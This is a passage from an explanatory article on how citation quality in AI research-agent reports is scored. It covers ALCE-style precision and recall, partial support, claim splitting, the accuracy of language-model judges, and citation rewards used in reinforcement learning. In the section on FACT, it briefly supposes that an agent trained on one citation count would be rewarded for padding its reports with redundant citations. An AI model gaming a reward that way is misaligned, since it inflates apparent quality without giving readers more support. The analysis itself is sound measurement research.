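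Hirsch and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt of AI-Q's orchestrator, telling it not to use information without citations. Uncited outputs fell from 48% to 13% of AI-Q's errors. In a larger test of 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%, and a separate score for report quality stayed at 52.6. The standard errors for recall are between three and four points, so the gain in recall is less certain than the drop in the share of errors that were uncited outputs.

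### Can a citation cover the sentences after it?

Whether a claim counts as uncited depends on how much text a citation covers. Suppose the three unsourced facts in the library report directly follow a sentence that cites page [1], and that the page gives the number of maps and the age of the oldest one but not the number of staff. If a citation covers only its own sentence, the score is 5/6 over cited claims and 5/9 over all claims that need a source. If the three facts inherit [1], as with DEER's back-tracking, the judge finds support for two of them. Both scores are then 7/9, or 78%, because every claim that needs a source now has a citation.

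Inheritance therefore raises one score and lowers the other, even though the judge uses the same page throughout. The score over cited claims falls because it now includes the claim about the number of staff, which was already unsupported but had been left out.

Writers often use one citation for several sentences, but it can be hard to tell which ones it covers. The six-class prompt instructs the model not to assume that a nearby citation covers a claim "unless it clearly does", which leaves much to the model's judgment. A reader has to make the same judgment with less help. Someone checking the number of staff would have to open page [1], fail to find the number, and then decide whether the agent meant to cite the page for it.

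## When does a citation count as one too many?

A report can also have more citations than its claims need. In the overlap version of the library sentence, "The library opened in 1932 and holds 40,000 maps [1][2]", page [2] gives both facts and page [1] gives only the date. A reader can check everything on page [2], so [1] is either a useful second source for the date or a wasted click. Metrics disagree about which it is because they use the name "precision" for different tests:

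| Test | A citation passes if | Overlap case |
|---|---|---|
| Need | the sentence loses its support without it | [2] passes, [1] fails |
| Contribution | its page supports at least part of the sentence | both pass |
| Topic | its page is about the same subject | both pass |

A third page about the library's architect would pass only the topic test. ALCE softens the need test by also passing any page that supports the whole sentence on its own. *DeepScholar-Bench* tests for contribution. The precision score in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* is closer to the topic test, because it counts any cited chunk that contains something relevant to the statement.

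### How a better source can lower precision

ALCE marks [1] as irrelevant in the overlap case because [1] alone does not support the sentence and [2] alone does. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. In the base case, where page [2] gives only the number of maps, both citations pass. The agent's sentence and page [1] are the same in both cases, but the score for [1] drops from 1 to 0 in the overlap case because page [2] also mentions the date.

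If page [1] also gave the number of maps, both citations would pass again, since each page would support the whole sentence. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow this kind of duplication, so they did not require the smallest possible set of citations. But under their formula, a redundant citation passes only if its source supports the whole sentence by itself.

The fault is worse when every fact has two sources. Suppose the sentence cites four pages, with the date on [1] and [2] and the number of maps on [3] and [4]. No page supports the whole sentence alone, and if any one is removed, the other three still support it together, so all four citations count as irrelevant. Precision is 0 and recall is 1. ALCE's limit of three citations per sentence rules out this exact case, but it can occur in a metric that uses the same formulas without the limit.

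In an appendix, Gao and colleagues give an example in which a sentence cites [2], [4] and [5], and [2] supports part of what [4] and [5] establish together. ALCE counts [2] as irrelevant, which they call a false penalty. They could not fix this because their entailment model had no label for partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly as a replacement.

Human raters agreed with ALCE on 66% of the citations it flagged as irrelevant, so about a third of the flags were false alarms. ALCE also missed about a quarter of the citations that the raters rejected. These errors partly cancel out, so average precision can be about right even when the metric penalises the wrong citations. For ChatGPT's answers to ASQA questions, citation precision was 76.6% according to the raters and 74.4% according to ALCE.

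*ALiiCE* reports an example of overlapping citations from a GPT-3.5 answer. One sentence makes two claims. Page [3] supports both and page [4] supports only the second, so ALCE treats [4] as redundant. *ALiiCE* tests each citation only against its own claim, so [4] no longer fails just because [3] supports the whole sentence.

The same method solves the library's overlap case if the agent writes "opened in 1932 [1] and holds 40,000 maps [2]". Each page supports the claim next to its marker, so precision is 100%, compared with 50% under ALCE. If both markers come at the end of the sentence, the parser doesn't split it and [1] fails again. A metric that assigns both citations to both claims gives 75%, because [1] fails only for the number of maps.

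But checking smaller units can also miss surplus citations. In another example from *ALiiCE*, a sentence cites [3] after the date a movie began filming and again after its release date. Both citations get full marks, although one at the end would have been enough. Human annotators rated these citations as not useful because the repetition did not make the sentence easier to read or check. They found citations inside sentences useful in only 33% to 63% of the responses that had them, depending on the model and dataset.

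### Giving credit for partial support

The human raters in the audit by Liu and colleagues could label a citation as partial support, which avoids some of ALCE's false penalties. A citation with full support always passes. One with partial support passes only if the cited pages together support the whole sentence and no single page does so alone:

citation precision = (citations with full support + qualifying citations with partial support) ÷ all citations

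Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the health benefits of cycling. One cited page mentions better cardiovascular health and the other mentions lower cholesterol, so both citations pass. They did not want to penalise a system for combining information from several pages. All four citations also pass under this rule when the library's date and number of maps each have two sources.

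But the overlap case still scores 1/2, because page [2] supports the whole sentence and so the partial support from page [1] does not count. The rule can be strict about surplus citations. In one worked example from Liu and colleagues, three sentences are all fully supported, but only three of their eight citations count, so recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%.

Gao and colleagues gave their raters a more lenient rule. If the cited pages together supported the sentence, any citation that fully or partly supported it passed, even if another page supported the whole sentence alone. Under this rule the overlap case scores 2/2. The raters therefore applied a different test of precision from the metric they were supposed to check, which may account for some of the false alarms.

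#### A broader definition of relevance

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, tried to correct ALCE's rule without using a verdict for partial support. They argue that the rule over-penalises answers with many citations. If two pages contain the same information, ALCE may reject both, even though both contribute. This can happen only when neither page supports the whole sentence. If [1] and [2] both give the library's opening date and [3] gives the number of maps, ALCE rejects each of the first two because the other could replace it, but removing both would leave the date without a source.

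Under the new definition, a citation is relevant if it meets either of these conditions:

(a) its page supports the sentence alone

(b) its page supports the sentence when combined with some of the other cited pages, which do not support it without that page

In the three-page example, [1] and [2] both pass because either one completes the evidence on [3]. A page about the architect fails because it supplies no missing evidence. The paper's printed formula leaves out the requirement that the other pages be insufficient without the citation. Taken literally, it could pass the page about the architect because the other pages already support the claim.

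The overlap case still scores 1/2 with this correction, because page [1] could only be combined with page [2], which already supports the sentence on its own.

Qian and colleagues tested seven models with two worked examples in the prompt, and also fine-tuned six of them. Among the prompted models, the new definition raised GPT-3.5's precision the most, from 52% to 68% on ASQA and from 25% to 47% on ELI5. GPT-3.5 moved from fifth to first of the seven on ASQA and from last to third on ELI5. The other prompted models gained between one and eight points on these datasets.

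On a third dataset, WebGLM-QA, precision was lower under the new test than under ALCE's for 10 of the 13 models, in one case by almost eight points. This is puzzling, because any citation that passes ALCE's test should also pass the new one. The scoring must have differed from the written definition, which makes the gains on the other datasets a little harder to interpret.

Qian and colleagues also trained a second model, a *refiner*, to add and remove citations without changing an answer's wording. To create its training data, they tested every combination of the available references against each statement. After the refiner corrected the citations in GPT-3.5's ASQA answers, precision was 56% by ALCE's rule and 87% by the new rule. The refiner probably tends to cite every page that helps, which the new rule accepts and ALCE often penalises. Qian and colleagues report both scores because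 whether short or comprehensive citations are better depends on the use.

### Judging each page alone

Checking each citation separately against the whole unit has the opposite fault, because it penalises citations even when all of them are needed. FACT, the citation check in *DeepResearch Bench*, rejects both pages in the base case if its extraction model doesn't split the sentence.

The table compares the rules on four versions of the library sentence. In the double-sourced version, two pages give the date and two others give the number of maps. In the partial version, page [1] gives the date and page [2] gives neither fact. All the pages are about the library.

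| Rule | Base | Overlap | Double-sourced | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 2/2 | 1/2 | 0/4 | 0/2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2/2 | 1/2 | 4/4 | 0/2 |
| Qian and colleagues, as described in words | 2/2 | 1/2 | 4/4 | 0/2 |
| Raters of Gao and colleagues | 2/2 | 2/2 | 4/4 | 0/2 |
| Page supports something in the sentence | 2/2 | 2/2 | 4/4 | 1/2 |
| Page is on topic | 2/2 | 2/2 | 4/4 | 2/2 |
| Page supports the whole sentence alone | 0/2 | 1/2 | 0/4 | 0/2 |

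Judging each page alone gives 0 to both the base case, where the agent cited everything correctly, and the partial case, where the number of maps has no source. The topic test gives both full marks. A developer could not tell from either score whether the agent needs to find another source.

### How far apart relevance and support are

The study by Onweller and colleagues shows how much the choice of test matters. They gave their 14 models 130 research questions from *DeepResearch Bench* and BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Each model worked as an agent with web search and wrote a report with links. A program that used no language model split each report into sentences and matched them with the links, and another program downloaded the linked pages.

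Each pair of sentence and page then went through three checks. The first was whether the link opened. The second was relevance, for which a language model received up to 5,000 characters of the page and decided whether it was on the same topic as the sentence. The third was factual support, for which a language model compared the names, numbers, dates and other assertions in the sentence with the page. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the third check by reviewing 50 to 100 of the model's judgments by hand.

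Six of the 11 commercial models show how loosely relevance and factual support are related:

| Model | Relevant pages | Factual support | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 76.8% | 18.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% | 68.9% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 58.8% | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.7% | 47.7% | 46.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87.4% | 38.9% | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 48.5% | 32.2 |

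GPT-5.4 ranked second of the 14 models for relevance but tenth for factual support. Newer models have since replaced these models, so the individual scores matter less than the size of the gaps. A developer who measured only relevance would have thought GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost equally good at citing.

The support scores may be too low, however. The judge checks one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two pages produces two failures. Extending a link back to earlier uncited sentences can also pair those sentences with a page that was never meant to support them. Onweller and colleagues do not separate these failures from wrong citations.

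#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search, from a maximum of 2 tool calls to a maximum of 150. Almost all the cited pages remained relevant, but support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
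| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop from the shallowest to the deepest search was 42 percentage points. Relevance never fell below 92% for either model, so a topic test would not have detected the decline.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages still finds suitable ones to cite but is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the scoring method may also contribute. An agent that searches more has more pages to combine in a sentence, and judging each page alone penalises such combinations. The paper does not give the number of citations at each depth, and reports based on only two tool calls probably had few, so the high starting points are uncertain. The decline for GPT-5.4 is also uneven, occurring mostly between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150.

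Onweller and colleagues found a similar pattern between providers. OpenAI's models wrote the most citations but had support scores of only 39% to 59%. They suggest that citing selectively may work better than citing exhaustively. This is weaker evidence than the search experiment, because the providers' models differ in many other ways.

### Scores that ignore surplus citations

A metric can also give each sentence the score of its best cited page. In the overlap case, [2] supports everything, so the sentence gets full credit whatever is on page [1]. The agent could also cite ten pages about other libraries without lowering its score. This is reasonable if the metric only needs to check that the evidence is somewhere among the citations, but it doesn't measure how hard the evidence is to find. It also fails in the base case, where the best single page supports only half the sentence.

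FACT's count of effective citations, the average number of supported pairs per task, can even rise with every extra source. In the overlap case, the extraction model might list the date with [1], the date with [2] and the number of maps with [2]. All three pairs pass, so the sentence adds three effective citations. Citing another page with the opening date would add a fourth. A second source for the same date adds no new information to the report, even though *DeepResearch Bench* presents the count as a measure of how much valuable, supported information an agent provides. Training an agent on this count alone would reward it for padding its reports.

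The count also doesn't fall when an agent adds a bad citation. Only FACT's other score, citation accuracy, reflects that. The two scores together give a rough idea of how many bad citations a reader would meet:

| System, spring 2025 | Effective citations per task | Citation accuracy | Unsupported pairs per task, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research | 111.2 | 81.4% | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.8 | 78.0% | 12 |
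| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 32.5 | 93.7% | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 9.8 | 94.0% | 1 |

The last column estimates the number of unsupported pairs by dividing effective citations by accuracy to get the total, then subtracting the effective ones. The figures are approximate because FACT averages accuracy over tasks. Gemini produced by far the most supported pairs, but also about 25 unsupported ones per report.

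These accuracies are much higher than most of the support scores in the study by Onweller and colleagues, even though that study used newer models and took some of its questions from the same benchmark. The agents and judges also differed, but the unit of text being checked probably explains part of the gap. FACT checks an extracted statement against a page, while the newer study checks a full sentence.

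### When a second source is worth having

The main argument for redundant citations is that they make a claim more credible. Gao and colleagues point out that human writers often cite several sources for this reason, and that readers may want more than one for important claims such as medical advice. If a report gives the maximum dose of a medicine, a reader may feel safer with links to both the national regulator and a hospital guideline. If one page has a typing error or is out of date, the reader may notice by comparing it with the other.

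This works only if the sources are independent. Two websites that copied the dose from the same leaflet can repeat the same mistake. None of the precision tests checks where a page got its information, so they treat a copy and an independent confirmation alike.

The argument against redundant citations is that they take time to check. Gao and colleagues want high precision partly so that people don't have to read unnecessary passages. The time lost depends on what the extra pages contain. Suppose a sentence has five citations, and a reader opens them in random order until one supports the whole sentence. If all five do, the reader opens one page. If only one does, the reader opens three on average. In the overlap case the average is 1.5 pages, compared with 1 if the agent had cited only [2]. Full duplicates therefore add no reading for this reader, and most of the wasted time comes from pages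 that support little or none of the sentence. An auditor who has to check every citation, however, reads the duplicates too.

Placing each marker next to the facts it supports can reduce the work of checking while keeping the second source. In "opened in 1932 [1][2] and holds 40,000 maps [2]", a reader can see that they can check both facts by opening [2], and that [1] confirms the date.

Whether ALCE accepts a corroborating citation depends partly on how the agent divides claims among sentences. If a sentence gives only the medicine's maximum dose, and both the regulator and the hospital guideline confirm it, both citations pass. If the agent adds the manufacturer's name, which appears only on the regulator's page, ALCE counts the guideline citation as irrelevant, even though the guideline still confirms the dose. Gao and colleagues also told their models to cite only "a minimum sufficient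 subset" when several documents supported a sentence. A model that cited three pages anyway would lose no precision if each page supported the whole sentence.

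## How reliable are the scores from each unit?

A citation score can be wrong even if its formula makes sense. The judge may misread a page, and the model or program that splits a sentence into claims may change its meaning. Researchers look for these errors by comparing a metric's scores with human ratings, but human raters also miss things. A whole-sentence metric avoids splitting errors, but its judge must assess several facts correctly in a single verdict.

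### How closely the metrics match human raters

Gao and colleagues hired raters to check ALCE on a sample of answers from ASQA and ELI5. For recall, the raters saw the question, a sentence and all its cited passages, and decided whether the passages fully supported the sentence. ALCE's verdict matched theirs 85.1% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.698. Agreement on precision was lower, at 77.6% with a kappa of 0.525, partly because the raters' rule was more lenient than ALCE's.

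ALCE caught 82.3% of the sentences that raters considered insufficiently supported, and raters agreed with 84.2% of its failing verdicts. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that raters failed about 45 of every 100 sentences. ALCE passed about 8 of those 45 and failed about 7 of the sentences that raters passed. Roughly 15 verdicts in 100 were therefore wrong, but the share of supported sentences was off by about one point because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

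The errors cancel less well when a developer uses the metric to choose between answers. The table gives citation recall, in percent:

| System | ASQA, raters | ASQA, ALCE | ELI5, raters | ELI5, ALCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers by ALCE recall | 79.3 | 83.9 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 |

On ASQA, choosing the best of four answers raised ALCE's score by 8.6 points but the raters' score by only 4.6. Answers that ALCE passes by mistake are more likely to be chosen, so the chosen answers contain more of these mistakes than average.

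The human evaluation of *ALiiCE* used three annotators who knew the project well. They looked only at answers with citations inside sentences, split the sentences by hand and applied *ALiiCE*'s definitions. Across seven model set-ups on ASQA, *ALiiCE*'s precision differed from the annotators' by about 1 point on average, while ALCE's differed by about 9. This comparison favours *ALiiCE* because the annotators used its definition of precision. For recall, where the two definitions differ less, the average gaps were 2 points for *ALiiCE* and 3 for ALCE.

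*ALiiCE* also reports that the metric and the annotators ranked the models consistently. The two rankings nearly match on ASQA. On ELI5, LLaMA-3-8B with ten passages came second on the metric but sixth in the annotators' ranking, although the annotators' scores for six of the seven set-ups were within about three points of each other.

The kappa for recall on ASQA was 0.71, almost the same as ALCE's 0.698. But the two studies used different answers, raters and instructions, so we can't tell from these figures which unit is more reliable.

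### Do raters overlook small errors?

Agreement with raters is a good test only if the raters are right. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four benchmarks that label each machine-written summary as a whole, either faithful or unfaithful. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if its source supports every sentence, but Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators accept a summary when the source supports most of it.

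Zhang and colleagues had five open models judge each sentence separately, then combined the verdicts in two ways. The minimum is 1 only if every sentence passes, while the mean is the share of sentences that pass. A three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. They prove that if annotators follow the strict definition and the judge makes few enough independent mistakes, the human labels must correlate better with the minimum than with the mean, so a better correlation with the mean suggests that the annotators were lenient.

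Averaging the verdicts worked better than taking their minimum for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark, Qwen3-32B's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the labels when averaged and 0.39 when the minimum was used.

This evidence is a little weaker than it looks. A single wrong verdict can change the minimum completely, so the proof holds only if the judges are fairly accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 summaries by hand and estimated that the judges got 10% to 29% of sentences wrong. On the two benchmarks where the proof sets a limit on this error rate, all the estimates are below the limit, but most of the margins of error extend past it. HaluEval has no such limit, but it pairs reference summaries with hallucinated counterparts, so its labels seem to reflect how the summaries were made rather than a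 careful reading of them.

#### The same test inside sentences

A second experiment is closer to citation checking. Zhang and colleagues took about 10,000 summary sentences with human labels from two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, and had a model split them into claims. The sentences averaged 4.7 claims in TofuEval and 5.0 in MSumBench. The same five judges checked each claim, and the mean of the claim scores correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-32B on TofuEval, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum.

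Ten out of ten is not decisive, because strict annotators could produce the same pattern. Suppose every sentence has five claims, the source supports 95% of claims, and the judge gets 10% of claims wrong, all independently. Under the formulas in *Averaging Bias*, the labels of perfectly strict annotators would have a correlation of 0.48 with the mean of the judge's claim scores and 0.44 with the minimum. The mean has the higher correlation once the judge's error rate passes about 5%, well below the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for sentences.

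Their manual check is better evidence. All five judges rejected at least one claim in 13.9% of the TofuEval sentences that annotators had passed, and in 9.8% of the MSumBench sentences they had passed. Zhang and colleagues examined ten of these rejected sentences from each dataset and confirmed an error in four from TofuEval and five from MSumBench. One sentence gives a resolution's number as 20-0386 when the source has 21-0386. Another reports "unanimous support" for a resolution, while the source records only that "the ayes have it".

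If these 20 cases are typical, about one in twenty sentences that people passed contains an unsupported claim. The real share may be higher, because the check covers only errors that all five judges noticed.

#### Why agreement can favour a lenient metric

Suppose raters pass 100 sentences, five of which contain a small unsupported detail. A strict metric that flags only those five agrees with the raters on 95 sentences, while a lenient metric that flags none agrees on all 100. A developer who picks the metric with the higher agreement therefore gets the one that misses all five errors.

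The same problem affects the figures for ALCE. The raters may have been wrong about some of the 7 in 100 sentences that they passed and ALCE failed. Asking people about one claim at a time should make them less likely to pass an unsupported claim because the rest of the sentence is supported, but it means paying for several times as many judgments.

### How much does the splitter change the score?

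In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) kept the text fixed and changed only the splitter. They measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supports in 6,000 biographies, which 12 language models wrote about 500 people. Several of the splitters use prompts from earlier work, including FActScore, a metric for factual precision.

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Supported claims |
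|---|---|---|
| Prompt from *WICE* | 20.2 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis of the sentence | 28.1 | 33.8% |
| Prompt from FActScore | 32.6 | 35.3% |
| FActScore's examples with another instruction | 32.9 | 34.9% |
| Prompt with more finely split examples | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Grammar parser, with a model tidying up the output | 33.2 | 24.1% |

With prompted models, the average score changed by only about two points, even though the number of claims more than doubled. Scores for individual systems changed more. GPT-4's biographies scored 56.1% with one prompt and 51.1% with another, a difference large enough to reverse a close comparison between two systems.

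The grammar parser's much lower score reflects the parser's errors more than errors in the biographies. It turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which a Wikipedia article is unlikely to state. Only 86% of its claims followed from the original sentence, compared with 94% to 98% for the prompts.

The worked examples in a prompt affected the number of claims more than the wording of the instruction did. Two prompts with the same examples but different instructions produced almost the same number of claims, while more finely split examples added about ten claims per biography. Some prompts also produced overlapping claims. For the library, these might be "The library opened", "The library opened in 1932" and "The library opened to the public in 1932", so a wrong year would count as two errors.

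Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence doesn't support. Doing so raised the average score with every splitter by about 3 to 4 points, because the writer no longer lost points for claims the splitter had invented. But scores still differed between prompts by about as much as before, ranging from 35.6% to 38.0%, because the filter doesn't remove the effect of coarser or finer splitting.

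These were older models, and newer splitters seem to make fewer serious mistakes. Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 segments of veterinary answers and found problems in the claims from 11 (9%). In five of these, the claims slightly changed the meaning, and the rest mostly had incomplete splits or unclear references. Correcting the claims by hand changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120 segments.

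*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tests models that split sentences into claims against 635 sentences that people split by hand. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, reached an F1 of 81.8 out of 100 by adding missing context and then splitting one sentence at a time. Splitting a whole response in one pass gave lower scores. Because the comparison relies on shared words, a correct claim worded differently can lose points.

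The clumsy grammar that parsing mistakes introduce in *ALiiCE* rarely affects the judge's verdict. Tidying up the claims left 1,930 of 1,935 verdicts the same on ASQA and 3,891 of 3,923 on ELI5. This doesn't show that sentences were cut in the right places, and many of the claims were probably whole sentences that the parser didn't need to cut.

### When does splitting help the judge?

Studies of fact-checking disagree about whether splitting a claim into smaller ones improves the final verdict. Akhter and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how the evidence is matched to the smaller claims, which determined whether splitting helped in their test on Twitter rumours. Repeating all the evidence for every smaller claim also failed to help on two other fact-checking datasets.

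The number of facts in a statement also matters. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a statement matches an image. When a model judged the whole statement at once, accuracy fell from 77% for statements with one fact to 64% for those with four or more. But judging each fact independently did worse than the other methods for statements with two or more facts. The best method for statements with many facts let the model split them itself. Images are very different from cited web pages, so these results are only suggestive.

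Judging facts independently fails, probably because facts depend on each other for their meaning. As a remedy, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has the judge check each fact, then check it again with the full claim as context. The paper argues that neither very small nor very large units are ideal, since a minimal fact often can't be understood on its own.

The best size also depends on the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that a judge's confidence in its verdicts closely tracked its accuracy, and used that confidence to train a splitter. According to a summary in *CREDENCE*, a later splitter trained to suit its judge improved fact-checking by up to 6.24 points of macro-F1. Fitting the splitter to the judge helps accuracy but makes scores harder to compare, because a developer who replaces the judge may also need a new splitter, which changes the number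 of claims.

### How accurate are language model judges?

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on a long report covering 25 topics. They had altered about 60% of the cited claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. The report contained 624 pairs of text and cited page. For each pair, every judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the text, for a total of 1,248 decisions per judge.

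Six models proposed the correct answers. A person then reviewed every answer and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among those six models, which may have helped them.

The table gives the results for factual support. F1 combines recall, the share of supported citations that a judge passes, with precision, the share of passed citations that are supported. Cost is relative to the cheapest judge.

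| Judge | F1 | Kappa | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 0.701 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 0.653 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 0.649 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.632 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 0.580 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 0.615 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 0.590 | 1 |

The margins of error all overlap, so we can't tell from this test which judge is best at checking support. Price is a poor guide to how well a judge performs. For relevance, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1, at 0.908, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at 0.700. All eight judges marked fewer pages as relevant than were marked relevant in the human-reviewed answers. Judges often disagreed about pages that were on the right topic but didn't support the claim, partly because the instructions for relevance also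 mention supporting information.

#### Strict and lenient judges

Judges with similar F1 can make opposite mistakes. Only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, had factual support. The counts below follow approximately from the published rates:

| Error on factual support | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a supported citation | 21 of 115 (18%) | 54 of 115 (47%) |
| Accepted an unsupported citation | 71 of 509 (14%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |

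Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges' main problem is being too strict. The judges caught about 86% of even the subtlest alterations, but most of them also rejected many good citations. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern well. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted more citations than it wrongly rejected, though this is partly because so few of the citations were good.

The effect on a score follows from the two error rates:

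measured score = true score × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − true score) × false acceptance rate

If the pages really support 70% of a report's citations, and the judges' error rates stay the same, the score would be about 61% with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and about 38% with GPT-OSS-120B. A real improvement of ten points would raise the score by about seven points with GPT-5.4-mini and five with GPT-OSS-120B. Scores from different judges are therefore hard to compare, even if both judges rank systems in the same order.

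However, the error rates may differ on other reports. The benchmark is a single report full of deliberate errors, and the judges' ranking changed considerably on the 378 decisions that the labelling models had disputed.

### How the errors combine

Suppose a report has 100 sentences with five claims each, and the cited pages support all 500 claims. If the judge wrongly rejects one claim, the average over claims falls from 100% to 99.8%. If a sentence passes only when all its claims do, the whole sentence fails and the score falls to 99%. The difference grows quickly when the judge makes more mistakes:

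| Supported claims that the judge rejects | Average over claims | Sentences in which every claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% |

The sentence scores fall for the same reason that long sentences score lower when some claims lack support, but here the judge's errors cause the drop and nothing is wrong with the report. The table assumes that these errors are independent. If they cluster, for instance because a page didn't load properly, fewer sentences fail.

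False acceptances do much less harm under the all-or-nothing rule. Suppose one of a sentence's five claims is unsupported, and the judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported ones. The sentence then passes only about 7% of the time. This rule therefore tends to lower scores, while averaging the claim verdicts lets the two kinds of error partly cancel.

ALCE avoids compounding errors across subclaims by asking for one verdict on the whole sentence, but that verdict is harder to get right. At GPT-4's accuracy on the *WICE* subclaims, a judge with independent errors would get every subclaim in an average sentence right about 80% of the time, compared with GPT-4's 77% on whole sentences. Splitting a sentence and counting it as supported only if every subclaim is supported would therefore gain very little. Splitting helps more if the subclaim verdicts are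 averaged or shown to the reader.

*Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that splitter errors can make a sentence's verdict wrong even when the judge makes no mistakes. If the splitter leaves out the one unsupported claim, the remaining claims pass and so does the sentence. If it invents a claim, a supported sentence fails. The splitter can also leave two claims joined. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that such claims often passed when the evidence covered only part of them.

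Letting the judge abstain limits some of the damage from wrong verdicts. Akhter and colleagues found that "unverified" verdicts on smaller claims distorted the final verdict much less than confident wrong ones did. A citation metric with only two verdicts doesn't let the judge abstain.

### What each unit costs

Checking smaller units takes more calls to the judge. The estimates below are for a report of 100 sentences, each with five claims and two citations:

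| What the judge checks | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| Each sentence with both pages, for recall only | 100 |
| Each sentence with each page separately | 200 |
| Each sentence, for ALCE's recall and precision | up to 300 |
| Each claim with the one page matched to it | 500 |
| Each claim with both pages, for ALCE's recall and precision | up to 1,500 |

The claim-based methods also need calls to split sentences into claims. This takes 5 calls if the model receives 20 sentences at a time, or 100 if it receives them one by one. Discarding claims that don't follow from the original sentence takes another 500 short calls. With 2.7 claims per sentence, as in *WICE*, the last two rows of the table would fall to 270 and 810.

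Developers can reduce these numbers by checking several claims in one call. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains models to write summaries, uses the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to split passages and a stronger model to check the claims in batches. If one call covers all five claims in a sentence, the 500 calls become 100, and the judge reads each page only once per sentence. Leung and colleagues do not determine how batching affects accuracy. One risk is that a judge may be more likely to pass a fifth claim after passing the first four.

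The choice of judge can affect the cost more than the choice of unit. At the prices in the benchmark, 500 claim checks by GPT-5-mini would cost about a fifth as much as 100 sentence checks by Claude Opus 4.6, if the calls are equally long.

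## How are citation rewards for research agents computed?

Reinforcement learning makes answers with a high score, or *reward*, more likely. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common algorithm for training research agents, has the agent write several reports on the same question and compares each report's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward of the report − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

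Suppose four reports on the map library get rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the first report has an advantage of about 1.4, the middle two have 0, and the last has about −1.4. Training then makes the choices in the first report more likely and those in the last less likely.

Only differences between rewards within a group count, so a judge that is equally strict with every report does less harm in training than in a benchmark. If citation recall were the whole reward, and the judge wrongly rejected a fifth of the supported claims in every report, all the rewards would shrink by a fifth and the advantages would stay the same. Errors that affect some reports more than others don't cancel out.

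GRPO also gives the same advantage to everything the agent wrote in a report. Checking by sentence or by claim therefore affects the size of the reward, but GRPO receives no information about which sentence or claim lowered it. An earlier sentence-based method did use that information.

### A reward for each sentence and citation

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used ALCE's tests to train LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model that is now very old. The model did no research of its own, since a retrieval program supplied five passages for each question. The citation part of its reward is:

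citation reward = 0.2 × (supported sentences − other sentences) + 0.2 × (precise citations − other citations)

The reward uses ALCE's formulas to determine which sentences are supported and which citations are precise. A third term adds 0.2 for each expected fact the answer contains and subtracts 0.2 for each one it leaves out.

In the base case of the library example, the sentence and both citations pass, so the citation reward is 0.6. In the overlap case, ALCE rejects citation [1] and the reward falls to 0.2. In the partial case, the sentence and both citations fail, so the reward is −0.6. Unlike ALCE's own scores, the reward is a sum, so ten good sentences get ten times the reward of one.

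Training had three stages:

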